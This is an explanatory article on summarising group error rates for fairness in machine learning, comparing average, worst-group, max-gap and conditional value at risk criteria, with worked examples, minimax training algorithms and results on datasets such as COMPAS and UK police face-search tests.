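# Worst-case and conditional value at risk criteria for fairness across groups

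## What are group error rates, and how can they be combined into one number?

Group fairness is the part of machine learning research that studies how well a predictive model works for different groups of people, such as women and men, or older and younger borrowers. Models that sort loan applications or search for a face among police photographs seldom make mistakes at the same rate for every group. Anyone choosing between two models, or deciding whether one is fit for use, therefore needs a rule for combining the groups' error rates into one number. The rule can take the average, the highest rate, or the difference between the highest and lowest rates. Another option is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which in finance is the average loss over the worst few per cent of outcomes. In fairness research, it is the average error rate over the worst-served groups. Each of these rules can lead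 to a different choice of model.

### Error rates by group

A classifier is a model that takes the features of a case (an applicant's income, the pixels of a photograph) and returns a label, such as "will repay" or "same person". A loss function scores each label against the truth. The simplest is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average over a set of people is the share the classifier labels wrongly. Models that predict a quantity need a loss that reflects the size of the error, such as the squared distance between prediction and outcome. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race or age band, that anti-discrimination law or policy covers. The group error rate is the average loss over the members of one such group.

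A group's error rate covers two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a "yes" where the truth is "no", and a group's false positive rate is the share of its true "no" cases that get a "yes". A false negative is a "no" where the truth is "yes", and a group's false negative rate is the share of its true "yes" cases that get a "no". Some fairness criteria compare things other than mistakes, such as demographic parity, which compares how often the classifier returns "yes" in each group, whether or not the answer is correct.

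Error rates can differ widely between groups, as they do in police face search in the United Kingdom. Police forces and other agencies there run about 25,000 searches a month in which software compares an unknown person's face with some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran the test and published the full results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It ran 3,914 searches for people whose photographs were not in the test database, so any match was false. The software returns a match only if its similarity score exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of these searches produced a false match. The rate was 9.9% for Black women (with a standard error of 2.6 points), 5.3% for Asian men, 3.0% for Asian women, 0.4% for Black men, 0.1% for white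 women and 0.0% for white men.

At the stricter threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappeared for every group, but missed matches rose from 1.0% to 8.1% of the searches where the right person was in the database. Black men had the highest rate of missed matches, at 17.0%, compared with 1.0% for Asian men. (The difference between Black men and Black women, at 9.9%, was just short of statistical significance, while the difference between Black and white subjects was significant.) Which group is worst served therefore depends on the type of error and the threshold. For the same reason, a false positive rate means little on its own. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) note in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a classifier that always answers "no" has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

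A group's error rate measures harm to that group only indirectly. A false match in a police search affects the person wrongly listed as a candidate. The National Physical Laboratory found that this person is usually, but not always, in the same demographic category as the person in the searched photograph. Officers then check each match by eye. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

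### Four summaries and four models

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, separate two choices that are easy to run together. The "base metric" is whatever one computes within each group, such as a false positive rate. The "meta-metric" is the formula that turns the resulting list into one number. Suppose there are k groups with error rates e₁ to eₖ, and group weights w₁ to wₖ that sum to one. Four meta-metrics matter most here:

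- the average error, w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ
- the worst-group error, which is the largest of the k rates
- the max-gap, which is the largest rate minus the smallest
- the tail average, or CVaR, which is the mean error rate over the worst-served part of the total weight, for instance the worst 40%

The groups can also be weighted in different ways. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) allows weighting by each group's share of the population, equal weighting, or weighting by the importance a policy assigns to each group. In the police test, the overall false match rate was 2.7%, but the unweighted mean of the six group rates is 3.1%, because white volunteers, who had almost no false matches, were the most numerous. The worst-group error and the max-gap ignore weights, so even a very small group can determine either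 of them.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to fit a predictive model, searches a class of candidate models for the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, write this average as a weighted mean of the group error rates, where each group's weight is its share of the data. If a group supplies 2% of the data, cutting its error rate by 45 percentage points improves the ERM objective as much as cutting the error rate of a 90% majority by one point. Weighted ERM, which Diana and colleagues use as a building block, lets the designer give some examples more influence than others.

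This example shows how the four summaries can disagree. It compares four models on five groups of equal weight, with error rates in per cent. The tail average covers the worst 40% of the weight, which here means each model's two worst groups. Bold marks the lowest figure in each of the last four columns.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Group 5 | Average | Worst group | Max-gap | Mean of worst two |
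|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 20 | **10** | 20 | 16 | 17.5 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 13.4 | **18** | 9 | 18 |
| C | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | **0** | 19 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 19 | 11.6 | 19 | 12 | **16.5** |

Each model is best on one criterion. If these were the only candidates and the groups were equally large in the training data, ERM would return A. With 1,000 people in each group, A makes 500 mistakes, D 580, B 670 and C 950. But A's mistakes are concentrated in groups 4 and 5. B lowers the highest error rate from 20% to 18%, but only group 5 benefits, with 20 fewer mistakes. Every other group does worse than under A, including group 4, whose error rate was already high. Compared with B, D raises group 5's error rate by one percentage point and lowers each of the others by between two and four. The worst-group criterion still ranks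 B above D because it depends only on the highest rate.

C has perfect equality, but no group does better under it than under D, and four do much worse. Preferring C to D is levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making better-off groups worse off without helping anyone.

These results depend on weighting the groups equally. If group 5 made up 80% of the population and the others 5% each, the average error would be 17.5% for A and 16.85% for B, so B would be better on the average as well. The results also depend on the share of the total weight that the tail average covers. With equal weights, a tail average over only the worst group, rather than the worst two, is the same as the worst-group error, so B is better. If it covers all five groups, it is the ordinary average, and A is better.

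### Levels and gaps

The max-gap measures how far apart the groups' error rates are, so it would stay the same if every rate rose by ten points. The other three summaries (the average, the worst-group error and the tail average) measure how high the rates are, with different weight on the highest ones. Diana and colleagues make this distinction between worst-case outcomes across groups and the more usual differences between group outcomes.

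There are several ways to measure gaps, just as there are several ways to measure levels. *Fair Enough*, a study of evaluation practice in language processing, lays out the parallel: *Fair Enough* (2023) treats the quantity to combine (a group's score, or its gap from the others) as one decision and the manner of combining (an ordinary mean, a mean that stresses large values, or the extreme alone) as another. So the operation behind the tail average can work on gaps too. Take each group's distance from the average error, in either direction, and average the largest few distances. This is the CVaR of gaps, the measure that Monteiro Paes and colleagues study. They also use "max-gap" for the largest distance from the average, where others mean the difference between the highest and lowest rates. For the four models, in percentage points:

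| Model | Highest minus lowest rate | Largest distance from average | CVaR of gaps (two largest distances) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 |
| B | 9 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 12 | 7.4 | 6 | 4.4 |

All four columns give the same ranking of the models (C, B, D, A), and the average error gives the reverse. Real models may not follow this pattern, but in this example the choice between levels and gaps affects the ranking more than the choice of gap measure. With two groups of equal weight, the gap measures are nearly equivalent. Williamson and Menon show that the standard deviation is then half the difference between the two error rates.

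With more groups, different measures of the gap can give different results. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) takes the average, maximum and variance of the differences between all pairs of groups, because one extreme pair is a different problem from rates that are evenly spread. Ratios are also common. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for face verification, reports both the difference between the highest and lowest false match rates and their ratio, but warns that the ratio becomes unstable as the lowest rate approaches zero. The ratio is undefined for the police software because the rate for white men was 0.0%.

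Gap measures dominate practice, at least where people set out to measure disparities. Lum and colleagues collected the meta-metrics they could find in research papers and open-source tools, and all of them measured spread: differences, ratios, distances from the average, and an inequality index borrowed from economics. That result was almost guaranteed because they were looking for measures of disparity, but the list still shows what an auditor is likely to find in a standard toolkit.

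The term "worst case" is used in two ways. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the max-gap as a "worst-case" metric, and *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech recognition and related systems, says that the largest difference between two groups prioritises "worst-case equity". Both use the term for the widest gap between groups, while work on minimax fairness uses it for the highest group error rate. Of the four models, C is best if the worst case is the widest gap, and B is best if it is the highest error rate.

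Some objectives mix the two families. Williamson and Menon propose minimising the average error plus λ times a measure of deviation. With the standard deviation as that measure, A minimises the objective when λ = 0, D when λ = 1 and C when λ = 2. In choosing λ, the designer still has to decide how much extra average error to accept for a given reduction in spread.

### More attributes, more groups

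When there are only a few groups, each with plenty of data, a summary number isn't strictly necessary because one can read the error rates off a bar chart. Lum and colleagues observe that several of the best-known findings of unequal performance were made in roughly this way. The method stops working for a practitioner with dozens of groups and hundreds of candidate models.

Combining attributes quickly produces dozens of groups. The number of combined groups is the product of the number of categories in each attribute, so k attributes with at least two categories each give at least 2ᵏ groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with six options for religion, seven for race, twenty for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. These options give 2,520 groups, without including sex or age.

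Checking each attribute separately keeps the number of groups down but can miss gaps between combinations of attributes. Suppose a model is wrong for 20% of older women and 20% of younger men, and never wrong for younger women or older men. If the four groups are equally large, women and men both have an error rate of 10%, and so do the old and the young. The max-gap is zero on either attribute but 20 percentage points across the four combined groups. This pattern is called fairness gerrymandering, which *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) traces to work by Kearns and colleagues in 2018. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) states more generally that equal rates on every single attribute put no limit on the gap between combined groups.

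The best-known real instance is Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face analysis. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts that the systems they tested were wrong more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, by as much as 34 percentage points. The British police test shows the same pattern. Its false match rate was 5.5% for Black subjects and 3.8% for women, and nobody could have worked out from those two figures that it was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

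The summaries can differ more as the number of groups grows. Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of people in every group except one, where it is wrong for 50%. With five equal groups, the average error is 14%, which is high enough to prompt a closer look. With 2,520 equal groups, the average is 5.02% and the tail average over the worst tenth of groups is only 5.2%, while the worst-group error is still 50% and the max-gap is still 45 points. An auditor who relies on the average will miss the one badly served group, and in practice so will an auditor who relies on a wide tail.

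The extremes have the opposite weakness, since small groups yield unreliable rates. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) cites the shortage of samples per combination as a reason methods built for single attributes do not carry over to combined ones. In the Adult income dataset, a common fairness benchmark, Lum and colleagues found combinations of race and gender with fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band with exactly one. The measured error rate of a group of one is either 0% or 100%, so a single mistake there raises the model's worst-group error to 100%.

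## What does minimising the worst group's error guarantee?

Minimax group fairness is the criterion that picks the model with the lowest worst-group error. Write eᵢ(h) for the error rate of model h on group i, and H for the class of candidate models. The minimax problem is to find the h in H that minimises

max { e₁(h), e₂(h), …, eₖ(h) }

Of the four models in the example, B has the lowest worst-group error, at 18%. The minimax rule has a long history in scheduling and fair division. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, brought it to classification and tested it on cases including hospital mortality and skin lesions. They argue that in fields like medicine, a model should come as close to equal performance as it can without doing unnecessary harm. They assume the labels in the training data are trustworthy. If the labels reflect past discrimination, a model can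 reproduce that discrimination in every group and still have a low worst-group error.

The criterion applies to a single model that all groups share. If each group could have its own model, developers would not need to trade one group's errors against another's. *Convergent Algorithms for (Relaxed) Minimax Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020), the first version of *Minimax Group Fairness*, gives two reasons why developers may not be able to use separate models. Groups overlap if they cover both race and sex, and in areas such as credit and insurance the law may forbid a model to use group membership as an input. Minimax training needs group membership only in the training data.

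### Ties below the worst group

The minimax objective depends only on the highest group error rate, so it can't distinguish between models that have the same highest rate. If B were unavailable, C and D would both be minimax solutions, because each has a worst-group error of 19% and A has 20%. But D is a Pareto improvement on C, since four groups have lower error under D and none has higher error.

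Martinez and colleagues rule out C by definition. Their "minimax Pareto fair" classifier is the one with the lowest worst-group error among the Pareto-efficient models. A model is Pareto-efficient if no other model in the class is a Pareto improvement on it.

This extra condition is not redundant even when each group's loss is a convex function of the model's parameters (one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points). The later paper *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) states that every minimax solution is Pareto-efficient in that case, which is slightly too strong. For example, a model could have one parameter w, with one group's loss always 1 and another's equal to w². Both losses are convex, and every w between −1 and 1 is a minimax solution because it gives the lowest possible worst-group loss, 1, but only w = 0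 is Pareto-efficient.

A minimax solution is guaranteed to be Pareto optimal if every group's loss is strictly convex. If another model were a Pareto improvement on it, the model halfway between the two would have a strictly lower loss in every group than the minimax solution. Its maximum loss would then also be lower, which is impossible. But strict convexity fails when a developer randomises between classifiers, because each group's expected error is then linear in the probabilities, so minimax solutions can still tie.

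One practical way to break ties between minimax models is to minimise the average error subject to a cap, γ, on every group's error rate. Diana and colleagues study this as their second problem. When γ equals the lowest attainable worst-group error, the solution is the minimax model with the lowest average error. If every group counts towards the average, this model is also Pareto-efficient, because any Pareto improvement would still respect the cap and have a lower average.

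Average error can be an odd tie-breaker for anyone who chose minimax fairness out of concern for badly served groups. Suppose two models have the same worst-group error of 18%. The first has error rates of 5% in three groups and 18% in the other two, which averages 10.2%. The second has 12% in four groups and 18% in one, which averages 13.2%. Minimising the average with worst-group error capped at 18% selects the first model, although it leaves two groups at 18% instead of one.

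The criterion in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) would select the second. It first minimises the highest error rate, then the second-highest among the models that achieve this minimum, then the third-highest, and so on. Plain minimax fairness stops after the first step. The full procedure always ends at a Pareto-efficient model, because any Pareto improvement would have a lower error at the first place where the two models' sorted error lists differ, and the procedure would have chosen it instead.

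This criterion is harder to use than it looks, because small estimation errors at the first step can have large effects later. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* gives an example with three groups and two classifiers, between which the developer may randomise. To use illustrative numbers, suppose the first classifier has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0%, and the second has 50.2%, 0% and 50%. The exact solution is the first classifier alone, since any use of the second pushes the first group above 50%. But if the developer estimates the minimum worst-group error as 50.1%, tossing a coin between the two classifiers becomes acceptable. The error rates are then 50.1%, 25% and 25%, so the third group's rate rises from 0% to 25% because of an estimation error of 0.1 percentage points.

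Estimates from a finite sample will have errors of that size. The paper therefore relaxes the definition. A model qualifies if it is nearly optimal at each step for some set of small slacks, rather than for the exact minimum values. The paper also limits the sum of the j highest error rates instead of the j-th highest alone, which makes the optimisation problem convex. With equal group weights, that sum divided by j is the tail average over j groups.

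### The comparison with equal error rates

The main guarantee of minimax fairness is that no group does worse than it would under equal error rates. The proof is short. Suppose H contains a model E with the same error rate, e, in every group, and let M be a minimax model. M has the lowest worst-group error in H, and E belongs to H, so M's worst-group error is at most e. For every group i, then,

eᵢ(M) ≤ worst-group error of M ≤ worst-group error of E = e = eᵢ(E)

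In the example, B is the minimax model and C is the equal-error model. B's error rate is lower than C's for every group, by 10, 9, 7, 1 and 1 percentage points.

The proof needs E and M to come from the same class, so it doesn't cover a model equalised by other means, such as a separate decision threshold for each group when H doesn't allow that. It also needs the same error measure and the same data for both models, and M must be a true minimum. The guarantee is weak in one respect, because "no worse" allows for no improvement at all. If B were unavailable, C itself would be a minimax solution, and only a tie-breaking rule would lead to D.

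In practice, few people insist on exactly equal rates. If E's rates lie within δ points of one another, the same argument shows that M is at most δ points worse than E for any group. For example, D has a max-gap of 12 points, and group 4 does 4 points worse under B than under D.

Martinez and colleagues also consider a policymaker who demands equality anyway. The developer can start from the minimax model and deliberately worsen the results of the better-served groups until they match the worst group's. Starting from B, this gives every group an error of 18%, still below C's 19%. They think policymakers should decide whether to do this, and algorithm designers should show them how much it would raise the better-served groups' error.

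If a model with equal error rates is Pareto-efficient, then by the proof above the minimax model must have exactly the same rates. With two groups and a continuous range of trade-offs, minimax fairness and minimising the gap select the same Pareto-efficient model. An exactly equal model may not exist on that range, and *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) notes that minimax fairness then selects the efficient point closest to equal risk. With three or more groups, the two criteria can select different models, because a model can narrow the gap by raising both the highest and the lowest error rates and still be Pareto-efficient if a third group benefits.

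### What the worst-served group's gain can cost

Minimising the worst group's error can leave other groups worse off than they would be under ordinary training. Moving from A to B lowers the error rate only for group 5, by 2 points. The rate rises by 3 points for group 4, the second-worst served under A, and by 5, 5 and 6 points for the other three groups. With 1,000 people in each group, that means 20 fewer mistakes for group 5 and 190 more for the others. The criterion favours any reduction in the highest error rate, however small, no matter how much it raises the rates of groups below that level. Whether that priority is justified is an ethical question, and supporters often cite John Rawls's argument for judging institutions by how the worst-off fare.

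The cap γ gives the designer some control over how much average error rises when the worst group's error is reduced. In the example, a cap of 20% leaves all four models available, and A has the lowest average error, at 10%. A cap of 19% excludes A, and D then has the lowest average, at 11.6%. A cap of 18% leaves only B, at 13.4%. Lowering the cap from 20% to 19% therefore adds 1.6 points to the average error, and lowering it to 18% adds another 1.8. Randomising between models allows averages between these values. With a cap of 18.5%, using B for a random half of the cases and D for the other half gives an average of 12.5%.

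Two groups tie for the highest error rate under B, which is typical of minimax solutions. If one group had a strictly higher error rate than all the others, and another model in the class served that group better, using the other model for a small share of cases would lower the highest rate, so the first model would not be a minimax solution. A minimax solution therefore either has at least two groups sharing the highest rate or already gives the single worst-served group the lowest error the class allows. The second case arises when one group is much harder to predict. The minimax objective then requires only that the other groups' error rates not exceed that group's, and how far below it they fall depends on the tie-breaker.

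### Training as a game

Martinez and colleagues show that, when the losses and the class of models are convex, every Pareto-efficient model minimises some weighted average of the group losses. So even when H contains infinitely many candidates, a developer can look for the minimax model by searching for the right weights. Martinez and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step, but don't prove that it converges.

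Diana and colleagues supply an algorithm with a proof. They treat training as a game between a regulator, who sets the group weights, and a learner, who chooses models. The weights start at the groups' shares of the data. In each round:

1. The learner finds the model with the lowest weighted average error under the current weights.
2. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's error rate under that model), where η is a step size.

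High-error groups gain weight exponentially. After T rounds, the output is a randomised model that picks one of the T models for each case with equal probability.

In the example with four models, suppose the regulator uses η = 1 and starts from equal weights. The learner picks A for the first 13 rounds, while the weights of groups 4 and 5 grow. D is then the best response for 18 rounds. By round 32, group 5 has so much weight that the learner switches to B and stays with it. After 1,000 rounds, the output uses B for 96.9% of cases, D for 1.8% and A for 1.3%, and group 5's expected error rate is 18.04%.

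The proof has two halves. Whatever weights the regulator sets, the learner can do at least as well as the true minimax model, whose weighted average error can't exceed its worst-group error. So the weighted error in every round is at most the minimax value. The regulator's updating rule, for its part, belongs to a family of methods with a known performance limit: averaged over the rounds, the weighted error falls short of the highest group's average error by at most √(ln k / 2T), for k groups and losses between 0 and 1. Put together, the worst-group error of the randomised model is at most the minimax value plus √(ln k / 2T). To come within ε of the minimum, the algorithm therefore needs

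T = ln k / (2ε²)

rounds. For five groups and a tolerance of one percentage point, that is about 8,000 rounds. For 2,520 groups it is about 39,000, so adding groups is cheap compared with tightening the tolerance.

The version with a cap γ has a much weaker guarantee. The regulator raises a group's extra weight when its error exceeds γ and otherwise lowers it, to no less than zero. The proven number of rounds is (1/ε² + 2k)² / (4ε²), or about 250 billion for k = 5 groups and an ε of one percentage point. This is a worst-case figure, and the paper's experiments still produced usable trade-off curves, but in practice the theorem guarantees little more than eventual convergence.

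Both theorems assume an oracle, a subroutine that finds the exact minimum of the weighted loss in every round. Linear regression with squared loss has one when no weight is negative, and the regulator never sets negative weights. No efficient method can find the classifier with the fewest weighted mistakes in general, so developers replace zero-one loss with a convex substitute such as log-loss, which penalises a classifier according to how little probability it gave to the true label. The guarantee then applies to log-loss, and Diana and colleagues call their algorithm a "principled heuristic" for classification error.

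How much this matters depends on the data. On records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, the trade-off between average and worst-group error had much the same shape under both losses. On data about 395 Portuguese school pupils, the curve for classification error was erratic, and the average and worst-group error often fell together, which could not have happened if the learner had been finding true minima.

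### A cheaper route

Retraining a model thousands of times takes a lot of computation. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2022) replaces each full retraining with a single small update. The algorithm measures every group's loss on a comparison set, draws a data point from the group with the highest loss, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to fit that point better. The final model averages the parameters from all the steps.

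For convex losses, Abernethy and colleagues prove that the excess over the minimax loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, plus a term for sampling error that depends on the smallest group. This resembles the rate of the regulator–learner game, but here T counts single updates instead of complete retrainings. A second variant, which passes through the whole dataset at each step, achieves 1/T. Averaging the parameters also yields one ordinary model, whereas the earlier algorithm's output is randomised. They see that randomisation as a problem where decisions seriously affect people, since two identical applicants could get different answers.

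They measured the saving by counting how often each method examined a data point in a survey of drug use, with 1,885 respondents grouped by country. The regulator–learner game needed about ten million examinations to converge. Active sampling needed far fewer, especially with a comparison set of only 20 people per group, and reached almost the same result, with a log-loss of 0.589 under both methods for respondents in the United Kingdom, the worst-served group. Respondents in the United States had a log-loss of about 0.41, so no other group tied with the UK for the highest loss. By the argument about ties, the model was therefore about as good for the UK group as any model in its class could be.

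Abernethy and colleagues also offer a softer version of the algorithm, which with probability p draws its next data point from the whole population instead of the worst-served group. On the drug data, varying p produced almost the same trade-off curve as varying the cap γ. The method also runs on neural networks, but without the guarantee. Researchers usually use the name group DRO for training neural networks on worst-group loss.

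### What the experiments found

The comparison most favourable to minimax fairness comes from COMPAS, a dataset of arrest records from Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. The task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. *Minimax Group Fairness* reports results for 4,904 people, grouped by race and by gender at the same time. The minimax model's group errors ranged from about 0.295 to about 0.325. An algorithm that equalised error rates brought every group to between 0.38 and 0.39, so every group, including the worst off, had a higher error than under the minimax model. These figures are in-sample, meaning they were measured on the models' training data.

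The proof implies the direction of this result, but the size of the gap may partly depend on the training methods. In the 2020 version's experiment on the bank marketing data, with groups for 12 types of job, the minimax model had a highest error of 0.22, while the equalised model had an error of 0.29 in every group. But the minimax model used logistic regression, and the equalising algorithm couldn't, because it needs negative weights. When both used the same substitute, a classifier made from a pair of linear regressions, the minimax model also ended up near 0.29 in every group, so its whole advantage had come from using the better learner. The COMPAS comparison is a fairer test of the two criteria because both algorithms used the paired regressions.

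Abernethy and colleagues ran three minimax methods on COMPAS with logistic regression and groups by race. Their results for the two groups with the highest errors show what the choice of loss can do:

| Method | Log-loss, African-American | Log-loss, Caucasian | Wrong predictions, African-American | Wrong predictions, Caucasian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana and colleagues | 0.6200 | 0.6132 | 32.8% | 32.9% |
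| Martinez and colleagues | 0.6196 | 0.6162 | 33.1% | 33.7% |
| Abernethy and colleagues (1/T variant) | 0.6196 | 0.6161 | 33.1% | 33.7% |

African-American defendants have the highest log-loss of any group, but Caucasian defendants have the highest error rate. The two methods with lower worst-group log-loss also have higher worst-group error rates. The differences are small, but a developer who minimises one loss and reports the other may be protecting the wrong group.

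Linear regression avoids this difficulty because the oracle is exact. Diana and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. The minimax and equalised models differed only in winter and autumn, where equalisation raised the error to the level of spring and summer without lowering it in either of those seasons. Bike rentals raise no fairness issue, but this is the paper's clearest example of levelling down.

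Their other regression example predicts violent crime rates in 1,594 American communities, grouped by largest racial group. Both versions of the paper give a starting mean squared error of 0.3 for mostly Black communities and 0.005 for mostly white ones, and a worst-group error just under 0.02 for the minimax model. The 0.3 is probably a misprint for 0.03. The crime rate in the source data, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), runs from 0 to 1, so predicting 0.5 for every community would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25, which is better than 0.3. If 0.03 is right, minimax training cut the highest error by about a third, rather than by more than nine-tenths. The error for mostly white communities rose to several times its starting value, from 0.005 to slightly below the new maximum.

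Results on new data are fewer but encouraging for large groups. With a quarter of the bike data held back, each season's error was nearly the same on that quarter as in training. In a dataset of internet connections grouped by protocol, the worst-group error was 0.0022 in training and 0.0029 on held-back data. However, a different protocol had the highest error on the held-back data, so even a small sampling error can misidentify the group that the criterion is meant to protect.

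### Capping false positives

In criminal justice, a false positive can mean that someone goes to prison by mistake, so a developer might want to minimise the highest false positive rate across groups instead of the highest overall error. The plain minimax problem is then useless, because a classifier that always answers "no" solves it by producing no false positives. Always answering "yes" likewise solves the problem for false negatives.

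Diana and colleagues therefore minimise the overall error subject to a cap on each group's false positive rate. On COMPAS, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst-served group. A cap of 0.05 raised the overall error to 0.39, and a cap of zero raised it to 0.44.

A rough calculation makes the cap of 0.05 look like a less attractive compromise than the paper suggests. If the model with no false positives is close to one that always answers "no", about 44% of the people in the data reoffended. Under the 0.05 cap, false positives can account for at most 5% of the other 56%, or 2.8 percentage points of the overall error. The remaining 36 points must be false negatives, so the model misses about four in five of the people who reoffended.

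## How does conditional value at risk lie between the average and the worst case?

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), or the tail average, is the average error over the worst-served groups that make up a share τ of the total group weight. At τ = 1, it equals the average error over all groups. Lowering τ moves it toward the worst-group error, which it reaches once τ is no larger than the weight of the worst-served group.

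### A measure from finance

*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024) traces the modern study of risk measures to the need of banks and insurers to know how much money to hold against future losses. One common answer is value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds only in, say, the worst 10% of cases. Its weakness is that it doesn't depend on how large those worst losses are.

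Royset illustrates this with two independent investments. Each loses $2 per dollar invested with probability 10%, and otherwise gains $1. Putting $1 million into one of them gives a value at risk of a $1 million gain, despite the 10% chance of losing $2 million. Splitting the money equally cuts the chance of a $2 million loss to 1%, yet the value at risk gets worse. CVaR averages the losses over the worst 10% of cases, which gives $2 million for the single investment and $0.65 million for the split.

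Group error rates raise the same problem. Under model A, the rate that only the worst-served fifth exceeds is 15%, and it would stay there even if group 5's error rate rose from 20% to 90%.

In 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath listed the properties of a "coherent" risk measure in *Coherent Measures of Risk*. CVaR has all of them, unlike value at risk. CVaR became practical to optimise in 2000, when Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* how to calculate value at risk and minimise CVaR at the same time. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile. Many papers state the level as α = 1 − τ, so α = 0.9 means the worst 10%.

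### Two ways to compute it

Rockafellar and Uryasev's technique rests on a formula with one extra variable, ρ. For groups with error rates e_g and weights w_g, the tail average is

minimum over ρ of { ρ + (1/τ) Σ w_g max(e_g − ρ, 0) }

Here ρ is a threshold, and only groups with error rates above it contribute to the sum. Raising ρ by one point adds one point to the first term and lowers the second by the combined weight of those groups divided by τ. The total therefore falls while those groups hold more than τ of the weight, and stops falling once they hold τ or less.

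For model A at τ = 0.4, ρ = 15 is one of the values that give the minimum, which is 15 + (0.2 × 5)/0.4 = 17.5. This is the mean of the two highest rates, 20% and 15%. At τ = 0.3, the tail covers all of group 5 but only half of group 4, so the minimum rises to 15 + (0.2 × 5)/0.3 = 18.3.

Splitting a group in this way is easy to get wrong. Royset notes that people often confuse CVaR with the mean of all outcomes beyond the value at risk. For model A at τ = 0.3, the value at risk is 15%. The mean of the rates strictly above it is 20%, and the mean of the rates at or above it is 17.5%, but the CVaR is 18.3%. Both means equal CVaR when losses vary continuously, but a list of groups has only a few distinct values. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers such cases.

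The tail average is also the answer to a maximisation problem, which mathematicians call the dual. Choose new weights q_g that add up to one, with no q_g above w_g/τ, and make the weighted mean error as high as possible:

maximum of Σ q_g e_g, subject to 0 ≤ q_g ≤ w_g/τ and Σ q_g = 1

At τ = 0.3, no group in the example can have a new weight above 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds. The worst choice puts two-thirds on group 5 and the remaining third on group 4, which again gives 18.3%.

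Royset explains the equivalence with two imaginary decision-makers. One trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes, while the other cares only about the average but suspects that the probabilities are wrong by a factor of up to 1/τ. They always reach the same assessment. For a predictive model, the tail average is thus the highest average error possible if the mix of groups changes but no group's share grows by more than a factor of 1/τ and the error rate within each group stays the same.

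The choice of τ decides which of the four models is best (figures in per cent, lowest in bold):

| Tail share τ | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | **18** | 19 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 18.3 | 18 | 19 | **17.3** |
| 0.4 | 17.5 | 18 | 19 | **16.5** |
| 0.6 | **13.7** | 16 | 19 | 14.3 |
| 1 | **10** | 13.4 | 19 | 11.6 |

B is best for τ below 0.25, D between 0.25 and 0.5, and A above 0.5. C is never best, because D is a Pareto improvement on it.

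Williamson and Menon, who brought CVaR into fairness research, compare the two ends of the scale to two positions in moral philosophy. The worst-group end resembles Rawls's maximin principle. The average, with equal group weights, resembles John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who judges a society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. Williamson and Menon also cite a 2005 experiment by Traub and colleagues on how people trade off fairness against total benefit. A position between Rawls's and Harsanyi's fit the answers best, which gives some support to intermediate values of τ but doesn't favor a particular value.

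### What a low tail average guarantees

The maximisation gives a limit on each group's error rate. Suppose a model's tail average at share τ is T.

- If a group's weight is at least τ, its cap w_g/τ is at least one, so all the new weight can go to that group. The maximum, T, is therefore at least e_g, which means that the group's error rate is at most T.
- If a group's weight is below τ, its new weight can be w_g/τ, with the rest on other groups whose error rates are at least zero. T is then at least e_g × w_g/τ, so the group's error rate is at most Tτ/w_g.

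For model A at τ = 0.4, the tail average of 17.5% limits each group's error rate to at most 17.5 × 0.4/0.2 = 35%. The highest actual rate is 20%, but the tail average alone can't give a tighter limit, because a model with 35% error in one group and none in the others would also have a tail average of 17.5%. A's average error alone gives a limit of 10/0.2 = 50%, and its tail average at τ = 0.2 gives a limit of exactly 20%, the highest actual rate.

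The argument for heavy groups also shows that any set of groups with a combined weight of at least τ has an average error of at most T. Suppose five groups hold 50%, 30%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the weight, and τ is 0.1. Each of the three largest groups then has an error rate of at most T. For the two smallest, T limits only their average error rate, so one could have an error rate of 2T if the other's were zero.

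With many small groups, the limit for a single group becomes too loose to be useful. With 2,520 equal groups and τ = 0.1, the limit for each group is 252 times T, which exceeds 100% and so rules out nothing unless T is below about 0.4%.

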